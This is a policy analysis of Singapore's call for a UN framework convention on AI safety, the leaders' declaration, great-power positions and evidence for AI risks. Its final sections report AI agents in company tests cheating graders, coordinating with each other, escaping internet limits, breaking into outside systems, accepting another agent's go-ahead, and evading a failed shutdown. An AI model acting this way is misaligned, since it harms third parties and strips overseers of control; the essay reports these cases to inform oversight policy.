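The leaders first asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The Panel had found that companies largely design the tests for their own models, and independent evaluation would change that. But the leaders did not say who decides which evaluators are qualified, or what should happen if a model fails. Testing before deployment also comes too late to prevent some of the incidents in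 the preamble. OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using the model. A rule to prevent that would have to cover how companies develop and test models, not only whether they may release them.

The leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". Governments had left incident reports out of the UN dialogue when they set it up. Access to evaluation may matter most to Singapore and other countries that cannot thoroughly test a frontier model themselves.

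**An international institution.** Last, the declaration asks the UN's member states to use existing international bodies and agreements, and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability that states choose in advance, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The declaration does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed the threshold or what governments would do once they met.

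An institution could "enable verification" by approving test methods or training inspectors, and leave the checking to others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that the new body would "verify compliance", which would mean doing the checking itself.

Balakrishnan's speech five days later closely matches this request. He also used the verb "explore" and spoke of an institution. He did not ask for inspections, but his prime minister had by then signed a text that includes verification, so Singapore had already agreed to explore something close to them. Balakrishnan added the idea of a treaty. The declaration contains neither "treaty" nor "convention", and states could set up an institution without a treaty, as the General Assembly did when it created the Scientific Panel by resolution.

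### Whether it calls for binding oversight

Garekar reported that the declaration calls for "binding international government oversight" of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies. The official text does not support this and does not contain the word "binding". "Mandatory" occurs once, describing testing before deployment in the request to companies, but the text mentions no law that would require the testing. The declaration calls only for exploring the institution. It is also a political statement that nobody has to ratify, so it does not bind its signatories.

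The leaders may well want more than they wrote. Stubb said he encouraged UN member states to act so that there would be international bodies able to set standards, follow up on verification and call states together, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland. That goes further than exploring, but a government deciding later whether to support treaty talks can be held only to the text it signed, and any signatory could vote against a convention without contradicting that text.

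### Who signed, and when

The Finnish president's office put the declaration online early in the evening of 21 September, minutes before midnight in Singapore. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, was among the first signatories and announced the declaration in a post on 22 September. He wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and that governments had to "bring more countries along", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). The Dutch government also published the text on 22 September, which is probably why some accounts give that date.

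Reports disagree on the number of countries. The official list has 22 names, but two of them are Finnish, because both the president and the prime minister signed, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- *in Europe:* Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- *elsewhere:* Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

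Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission, for a total of 22 signatories. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a comment from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, gave 22 as the number of countries. Reports in October also gave 22. The declaration remained open to leaders of other countries, so the October figure may include new signatories, or it may repeat the mistake of counting the Commission as a country.

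Zeff and colleagues call the leaders behind the push "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers". This is a fair description of the group that started it but less so of the signatories, since seven of the 20 countries on the list are in Africa, the Middle East or Asia, counting Türkiye. No Latin American country signed at the start. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the European Union's 27 member states, only eight of which were on the list.

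Twenty countries are about a tenth of the General Assembly. They can sponsor a resolution, but to be sure of passing it they would need around eighty more votes, and probably more than that, because the Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

The countries with the strongest AI companies did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. Several signatories, including Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, have companies or institutes that train large models, but none of these was at the frontier in September, so the signatories were mostly asking for rules on models made in countries that had not signed.

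Not signing did not always mean opposition. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* highlighted France's missing signature in its headline, but President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week, and France had asked the Security Council to take up AI and security. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Both governments might join treaty talks, though Britain may prefer an agreement that it leads.

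### The United States

President Donald Trump spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day Wong announced that Singapore had signed. He rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. AsiaOne reports that he again called warnings about AI safety a hoax and compared them with warnings about climate change. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he was "not going to stifle growth" of something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

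No treaty wording could answer Trump's claim that the warnings are a hoax, because if he is right, there is nothing for a treaty to prevent. Drafting could address his argument about China, since a treaty that bound China equally, and that Americans could verify, would not take away the United States' lead. Støre took this to be Trump's main concern, and told the Wall Street Journal that he heard Trump saying that only beating China matters. The administration has also objected to the UN's role itself, for instance when it voted against the Scientific Panel's members in February.

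The same administration had been willing to control frontier models at home. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune. Washington therefore accepted some limits on AI, but it wanted to set them itself, case by case, and to keep other governments out of the decision.

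Executives of the companies that such limits affect took a different position. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council the day after Trump's speech and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals are close to the declaration and don't require a treaty.

The US position in September meant that the country with most of the frontier labs would probably not join a convention. Even a president who supported one would need two thirds of the Senate to ratify it. But negotiating a framework convention could easily take until Trump's term ends in January 2029, and American policy on this has changed before. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which passed without a vote.

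A treaty without the United States could still affect American companies. If its members agreed to admit only models that had passed an independent test, a company would have to take the test or give up those markets. The rule would be harder to ignore if more large economies took part. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. But Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding its best models and chips, which would quickly hurt a trading city like Singapore. A rule on market access would also not cover models that a company uses only internally or that escape during a test, the cases in which loss of control worries researchers most.

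### China

China was "not opposed" to international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (28 September 2026). This matches what Beijing had written since October 2023. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of that month, the Chinese government supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, wrote that AI should always remain under human control, and called for tests and assessments based on levels of risk. These written positions are close to those in the declaration, which China did not sign.

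However, China also uses the initiative to demand respect for national sovereignty and an equal right for all countries to develop AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of AI technology. The last point is aimed mainly at American limits on selling advanced chips to China. China may well raise it in treaty talks, which would give the United States another reason to stay away.

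In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its provisional seat. His government presented it as a way to help developing countries benefit from AI and to bring countries' rules closer together. China had already sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which passed without a vote in July 2024. China's offer is attractive to the many governments that, before the Geneva Dialogue, ranked capacity-building above safety.

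China's organisation could help or hinder a convention. Its members would get used to cooperating on AI, and Beijing might accept duties in a UN treaty in exchange for a leading role. But the Shanghai-based organisation would compete with a new institution under a UN convention for members, money and staff. Singapore does not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, so it would find it awkward if the first global AI organisation visibly belonged to one of them.

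Verification would be the harder test of China's position. Supporting oversight "within the UN framework" is easy as long as nobody has defined it. A government that insists on sovereignty may accept common standards and an annual meeting but still refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centres. The United States might refuse this too. One advantage of a framework convention is that it could begin before countries agree on verification, but a treaty meant to get rivals to slow down together could not work without such an agreement.

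### The Trump–Xi meeting and what the two governments had already accepted

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met on a state visit in late September. About ten days earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. On 27 September, during or just after the visit, Garekar described the two countries' efforts to set up a dialogue on AI safety as "nascent". A dialogue would give the two governments the kind of channel Tan had asked for, but it would not commit them to any limits.

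Such talks could build on earlier statements. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had thus already answered the question about the nuclear button that Balakrishnan put to the Assembly, although their statement included no means of checking compliance. In February 2026, after a summit in New Delhi, China and the United States, now under Trump, were among 86 countries that signed a broader statement calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The statement promotes voluntary initiatives and contains no binding commitments.

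Both governments have thus accepted general aims that came without duties or inspections. A framework convention that began with little more than aims and a yearly meeting would require only slightly more of them than New Delhi did. That may be too little to justify a treaty, since the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow frontier AI development.

An understanding between Washington and Beijing could also make a convention less urgent. The two governments could agree on thresholds and warnings faster than 193 states could, and their agreement could cover most frontier AI development. Small states would benefit from the lower risk, but they would have no say in the terms and no claim to the test results.

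### Türkiye

In his address to the Assembly, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Türkiye stressed the need for a common international legal framework for AI. Garekar called this similar to Balakrishnan's idea. Erdogan's proposal is a little less definite, because a legal framework could consist of several treaties or of existing law that states agree to apply to AI. But his call for a legal framework goes further than anything in the declaration, which Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, had signed.

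Erdogan's support is useful to Singapore because Türkiye is neither a small state nor a close follower of either AI power. It belongs to NATO and the G20, and it has often disagreed with Washington. If the two countries wanted treaty talks, they would first have to agree on what kind of legal framework they meant. They could then sponsor a draft resolution together and seek votes from the declaration's signatories and members of the Forum of Small States.

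## What Balakrishnan said on 25 and 26 September 2026

On 25 September 2026, Balakrishnan raised an AI treaty as a question in a conversation with a former prime minister. The next day, he told the General Assembly it was one option among several. Both times he opposed a halt to AI development and compared AI to a fast car that needs good brakes. He made a good case for safeguards, but he showed only that a halt would be hard to achieve. The rivalry that makes it hard could also keep the United States and China out of a convention.

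### The conversation at the Asia Society

*What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit* (Garekar, 2026) describes an hour-long exchange between Balakrishnan and Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now runs the Asia Society. Balakrishnan said that he was no "doomsdayer" but thought the risks of AI were very high. According to IANS, he named three risks: people could lose control of AI agents, rogue actors could use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, and convincing fake images and videos could damage public trust and political debate. Anyone who claims "absolute control of the kill switch is fooling you", he said, including the people who build the AI.

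Even so, Balakrishnan said he was "not a believer in putting a halt to AI development", nor in "just putting the brakes on AI". In the same conversation he said that a powerful engine needs brakes, so he seems to have meant that slowing down is not enough of a policy by itself.

Balakrishnan raised the idea of a treaty while describing the UN as a place where countries of every size and technological level can take part. He asked whether the world needed a UN convention on AI, and pointed to the law of the sea and climate change as subjects on which negotiations had been difficult but necessary. These examples strongly suggest that he thinks a convention is needed, but he did not answer the question directly.

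Rudd and Balakrishnan spent much of the hour on why China is pushing so hard. Balakrishnan said that China missed the industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties as a result, so it has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". He admitted that he was projecting himself into China's motives, but analysts have read Xi's own words similarly. According to CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), they connected Xi's July warning of a "new historical injustice" in AI with a long-standing Chinese narrative about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

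If this reading is right, China's government believes its turn has come and will not readily agree to stop while it is behind. Balakrishnan put the American lead in frontier models at perhaps six months. China may also distrust a treaty that the leading country had a large part in writing, given the harm it suffered under treaties in the nineteenth century. Balakrishnan thought China wanted a level playing field and access to technology, so a convention would probably have to offer some of both.

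Rudd objected that China itself was playing on an "unlevel playing field", because the state subsidises its industry. Balakrishnan replied that China would keep its scientific edge and fierce domestic competition even without subsidies. Rudd accepted that both forces were at work, but said the subsidies were causing a political backlash in the United States and Europe. If Balakrishnan is right about China's edge, trade pressure will not stop China from being a leader in AI, and any rules that exclude it will fail to cover a major AI power.

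Balakrishnan also contrasted today's rivalry with the US-Soviet rivalry of the Sputnik era. He said that America, China and everyone else now build AI on the same mathematics, techniques and machines. This helps anyone who wants common standards, because one test could in principle work on both American and Chinese models. But it also means a country that slows down can lose its lead in months.

Balakrishnan and Rudd discussed how higher productivity in the West had once led to higher wages and a large middle class. AI may change that, because a company can become much more productive without hiring thousands of people or raising wages. China is in a more difficult position than the West. Its population is ageing and shrinking, which gives Beijing a reason to deploy AI quickly, but doing so could worsen youth unemployment and lead to unrest. Balakrishnan said Singapore was focusing on workers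 whose tasks AI would change.

Balakrishnan welcomed the talks between Trump and Xi but acknowledged concerns that the resulting guardrails were thin. "You need to start somewhere," he said. The next day he told the Assembly that bilateral and regional arrangements can complement universal rules but cannot replace them, AsiaOne reports. The two remarks suggest that he saw an understanding between the two powers as a first step towards universal rules.

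### The argument in the General Assembly

The national statement was mainly a defence of cooperation between states. Balakrishnan set three priorities for that cooperation: keeping to international law, reforming existing institutions where necessary, and making new rules and institutions for new technologies. AI belonged to the third, and he called it the "most urgent frontier". He had already given an example of technical rules that work, saying that common standards from the International Civil Aviation Organisation allow 100,000 flights to operate safely every day. Teo had made the same comparison nine days earlier.

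**The risks.** In the Assembly, Balakrishnan again listed loss of control and misuse, but he widened the third risk from fakes and public debate, his focus at the Asia Society, to political, social and economic disruption in general. The wider list is more relevant to governments that worry about jobs. It would also give a treaty a much larger subject, and one that safety tests do little to address, since an AI model that passes them can still put people out of work.

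Balakrishnan said, "The genie is already out of the bottle." He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of "the superpower rivalry and the huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models.

Balakrishnan said that driving a high-performance car quickly and safely takes a powerful engine and good brakes. He said rules "do not stop us or slow us down" but give people the confidence to move faster. He is right about cars, but a driver wants brakes because he will be in the crash himself, whereas an AI company can profit from speed while strangers suffer much of the damage. That is a good reason for the insurance and traffic rules he also mentioned. Good rules do sometimes slow people down, because a test before deployment is pointless if a company can release a model that has just failed it.

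Balakrishnan wanted shared rules because AI's risks cross borders. He said people in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore should all understand them as instinctively as traffic lights. This comparison makes agreement look easier than it will be. Nobody gains by reading a red light differently from everyone else, so countries tend to settle on the same meaning. The United States never joined the 1968 UN treaty on road signs and signals, but a red light still means stop there. Safety rules for AI are more like speed limits, which drivers want others to keep but are tempted to break themselves. Speed limits need enforcement, and Garekar mentions none for AI in her account of the speech.

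Balakrishnan said that no approach will last unless it gives all states a meaningful stake, including those without leading AI models, great wealth or strong armed forces. One reason is fairness. Another is that a company that dislikes the rules could move its data centres to a country that never accepted them, so even a small country with cheap electricity could undermine an agreement it had no part in. For many governments, a meaningful stake would mean training and access to AI.

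### The four concrete requests

Balakrishnan asked for four fairly specific things:

- *Testing before deployment.* He wanted it to be rigorous, but named no tester and no pass mark.
- *Clear limits on what autonomous systems can do.* The only example was the nuclear button.
- *Ways to intervene when such systems misbehave.* These could range from a switch in a company's control room to an order from a government.
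- *Human control of nuclear weapons.* He put this to the Assembly as a question. It should be the easiest of the four to agree on, since the United States and China had accepted the principle in 2024.

Balakrishnan was asking other countries for much of what his own government already recommends to companies at home, since Singapore's voluntary guidance on AI agents covers testing, limits and ways to intervene. His requests would fit a framework convention well, because each is short enough to be a treaty article but would need a later protocol to fill in the details.

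### The kill switch and OpenAI's halt system

Two months after Balakrishnan's remark about the kill switch, OpenAI described one in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), saying that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

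This does not prove him wrong. Thirty-five seconds is quick for a large company but slow for software. An agent that sends ten requests a second would send 350 in that time. Somebody also has to notice the problem and give the order. Stopping the output does not undo what the model has already done. A switch in OpenAI's own systems does not reach a copy running elsewhere, and no switch could reach every copy of a model that anyone can download.

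However, the word "absolute" makes his remark easy to defend. People accept flying even though no pilot has absolute control of an aircraft. For a treaty, it is more useful to know how quickly and reliably a company can stop a model, how often it practises, and whether outsiders can check. OpenAI's 35 seconds is at least a figure of this kind. A protocol could require every frontier company to provide one and have an independent evaluator time it.

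### The case for a halt

Rivalry and profit are good reasons to expect that a halt will be difficult, but they do not show that it would be a mistake. Balakrishnan trained as a doctor, and a doctor who doubts that a patient will quit smoking still thinks the patient should. His image of the genie has a similar weakness. Nobody can take back models that people have already downloaded, but a halt would mainly stop new ones from being built.

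Some American legislators want to do that by law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

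Someone who favours a halt could use Balakrishnan's car analogy to argue for one. Brakes make it safe to drive fast only once they are fitted, and the UN's Scientific Panel had found in July that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. On this argument, a halt should last until those controls exist. Governments could also lift a halt at any time, whereas the harm from some of the accidents it is meant to prevent might be permanent.

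To my mind the harder problem for the sponsors is who would stop.

A US law binds companies in the United States. Balakrishnan estimates that China is perhaps six months behind, so if the United States halted and China did not, the United States would lose its lead within about half a year. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, which matter a great deal to a country like Singapore that plans to prosper by using it.

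There are also options between a halt and full speed. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools to control the pace of automated AI research, and Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Balakrishnan's case against a halt is much weaker against these proposals, and a treaty with the "clear limits" he asked for could include one of them.

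Companies can also stop temporarily, despite the incentives that Balakrishnan described. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Balakrishnan gave both of his talks during that pause. An eleven-day pause hurts a company far less than an open-ended halt would.

### Whether the same rivalry blocks a convention

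If rivalry and profit can prevent a halt, they may also prevent a treaty with any force. Trump had rejected any international scheme for AI in his speech to the Assembly. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Even Macron, who wanted stronger oversight, acknowledged a global race to develop frontier models. China had dismissed the warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion.

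The best reply is that most safeguards require much less sacrifice than a halt. A country might lose a few weeks by testing its models while its rival skips the tests, but it could lose its place in AI altogether by stopping while its rival secretly carries on. Cheating on safeguards is therefore less tempting and does less damage, so governments can settle for weaker proof that the other side is complying.

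The two powers also share some dangers. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if terrorists get help with a biological weapon, or if an AI agent runs out of control in the banking system. Thorbecke doubted that the two governments could agree on much about AI but saw signs that they could cooperate on cross-border risks.

Rivals have made this kind of bargain before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although they kept testing underground and building more weapons. Balakrishnan takes a similar position on AI, that competition can continue but should be made less dangerous for everyone.

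This reply becomes weaker as the safeguards become more burdensome. A rule that delayed a much more capable model for a year would be close to a halt, and rivalry would work against it as it would against a halt. A convention could more easily begin with common tests and warnings about accidents than with strict limits on frontier models. The competition had not eased by mid-November, when the Lowy Institute's *US-China* called it fierce just before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

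### How news reports worded the proposal

IANS drew only on the Asia Society conversation, which may explain why its report includes the question about a convention but not the title Balakrishnan gave the treaty a day later. The report is datelined "United Nations", so readers could easily mistake it for an account of his speech to the Assembly. Garekar's main report covers the speech and, briefly, the conversation.

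Singapore's Malay and Tamil newspapers, Berita Harian and Tamil Murasu, belong to the same group as The Straits Times. Berita Harian's headline, *S’pura usul bentuk konvensyen rangka kerja PBB bagi keselamatan AI* (2026), means "Singapore proposes forming a UN framework convention for AI safety". Its summary closely follows Garekar's opening sentence, so the article is probably an adaptation of hers rather than an independent account of what Balakrishnan said. Tamil Murasu (2026) made the strongest claim, reporting that he stressed the need for a framework convention.

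| Report | Occasion | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IANS | Asia Society | "called for talks" on a convention |
| Garekar | General Assembly, with a part on the Asia Society | "proposes" a framework convention |
| CNA | General Assembly | "proposes" a UN framework |
| Zaidi | General Assembly | "urgent call" for rules, including "a proposal" of a convention |
| AsiaOne | General Assembly | "makes case for multilateralism" |
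| Berita Harian | General Assembly | proposes forming a framework convention (in Malay) |
| Tamil Murasu | General Assembly | stressed the need for a framework convention (in Tamil) |

Balakrishnan also told states to be ready to create new institutions "if necessary". Garekar then reported this more firmly, writing that Balakrishnan said they would be necessary. CNA's summary kept his uncertainty, saying that countries would "potentially" need a new institution.

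## The evidence for the three risks he named

Before Balakrishnan spoke, AI companies had documented a small version of his first risk. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, and the companies running the tests noticed late. The evidence for misuse is strong for hacking and weaker for biological weapons. AI's effect on jobs is still hard to find in the statistics. A treaty makes sense mainly for risks that cross borders in ways one country's law cannot handle, so misuse gives Singapore a much better argument than jobs do.

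### The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its cyber-security tests had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The tests asked agents to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI meant most of them to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways round both limits. They left one another messages on an internal service, shared what they had learned and looked for test answers elsewhere. In July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

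The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but they wrongly inferred that the grader would also check how they got it, so they carried on for days without improving their scores. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, which had rewarded it.

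Not every agent joined in. One called the others' activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another stopped because it doubted that it had permission, then went ahead when another agent left the message "GO". That should worry anyone who wants human oversight written into a treaty, because the agent looked for authorisation but accepted it from another agent rather than a human.

OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening. The first message dates from 12 May, and one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp what this meant. The decisive alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the tools' current version would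 have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the behaviour could be over a hundred times rarer when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at a total of three organisations. A mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models that they had no connection and were in a simulation. Three versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

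- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded on weak evidence that it was in a simulation. The harmful software it put online was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
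- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped on its own once it had worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is convincing where the model believed it was in a simulation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, although in two of the four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved better, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

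The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. They found out only because the company went looking and told them.

### The September reports and OpenAI's pause

In the next case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

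OpenAI published the rules on 16 September, with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. They cover new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). OpenAI chose which cases to investigate and publish, so the six reports don't show how common such behaviour is.

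Trouble has also appeared outside tests designed to bring out hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that occurred when the company's own staff used a model built for long tasks, and that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then paused training until 1 October, and also stopped testing its most capable models and using them with tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already paused some training for two weeks in August, the first time it had done so over safety. Kahn's *OpenAI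 pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July break-in had proved insufficient.

The September case was smaller than July's, but it is more informative about control. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August OpenAI had written that staff who receive one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was that severe, the company missed its own target within a month.

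Balakrishnan made his remark about the kill switch five days after this one failed. The failure was a brief, minor loss of control.

### How far these cases are from a catastrophe

The incidents show that capable agents sometimes go far beyond what anyone asked of them when they get stuck on a task and have a lot of computing time and reduced safeguards. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, applies only to Anthropic's tests, most of which may have offered no open path to the internet. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see even rare behaviour again.

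A catastrophe would require much more. An agent would have to keep running on computers its owner did not control after the owner had tried to stop it, and then do damage on a very large scale. In July the companies stopped the activity once they understood it. Anthropic found no model that had copied itself out of its test environment. OpenAI's agents often interfered with one another, and one sent a message saying that others had ignored its requests to pause.

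*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that scores cases from several sources, reports similar findings. In 25 cases an agent both overstepped its task and deceived people about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them "if applied". OpenAI did not apply it in July, and in September OpenAI monitored the run but failed to stop it.

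The catalogue necessarily omits any agent that successfully hid its actions. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence when models recognise that they are being tested, as the Scientific Panel warned.

Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched over 180,000 AI transcripts that people had posted on X from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 cases of apparent scheming, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. The number rose 4.9-fold in six months. But people tend to post the strange conversations, and many more of them were using agents by March. Some of the increase is probably real, but the transcripts cannot show how much.

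In September UN experts warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. That seems fair as a comment on these incidents, since the damage OpenAI and Anthropic described consisted of stolen credentials, some private data and a great deal of repair work. But OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to play down the July incident, called it a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Smaller harms can justify a treaty on testing and containment, just as aircraft crashes led governments to agree on aviation rules.

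**Borders.** The agents crossed borders easily. An American company's agents filled a German wiki, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials from servers in four regions. But the cause lay inside a few companies' test environments. An American law requiring secure test environments, monitoring and a working stop mechanism could have prevented most of what the companies disclosed. Singapore could not have achieved this with its own law, because it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Criminal hacking laws would not help much after the event either, since they usually punish people who knowingly break in, and nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations.

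National law could do a lot about loss of control, but mainly the law of the United States and China. That is a good argument for a treaty if both would join it, but otherwise a rather weak one. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, on the 28th, argues that a company should have to document its safety measures before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A treaty could make this a duty, although OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

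### Biological weapons

The best experiment on biological misuse found little evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people without laboratory experience and gave them a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

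So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect on that measure. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, though chance could explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out the idea that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have helped somewhat.

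The study also leaves out trained biologists, who would worry a security service most. They already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, and may benefit more from advice on a specific problem. By late 2026, the leading companies had also released several generations of models newer than those tested.

For newer models, the public has mostly had to rely on the companies' own judgements. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

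These judgements do not contradict the trial. A company that treats a model as dangerous is taking a precaution, usually based on what the model knows and can plan, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do in practice. Someone can get excellent advice from a model and still contaminate every sample. Anthropic's stricter rating in September is more credible than a company's assurance that its model is safe, because the rating brings extra safeguards and Anthropic had little to gain from it. The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with late-2026 models and include people with some training. Until then, Balakrishnan's warning about biological weapons is reasonable as a precaution but lacks direct evidence.

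### Hacking

AI has already been misused for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a China-linked espionage operation that used Claude to automate large parts of a global hacking campaign. The targets included government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers got into a small number of them, according to Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

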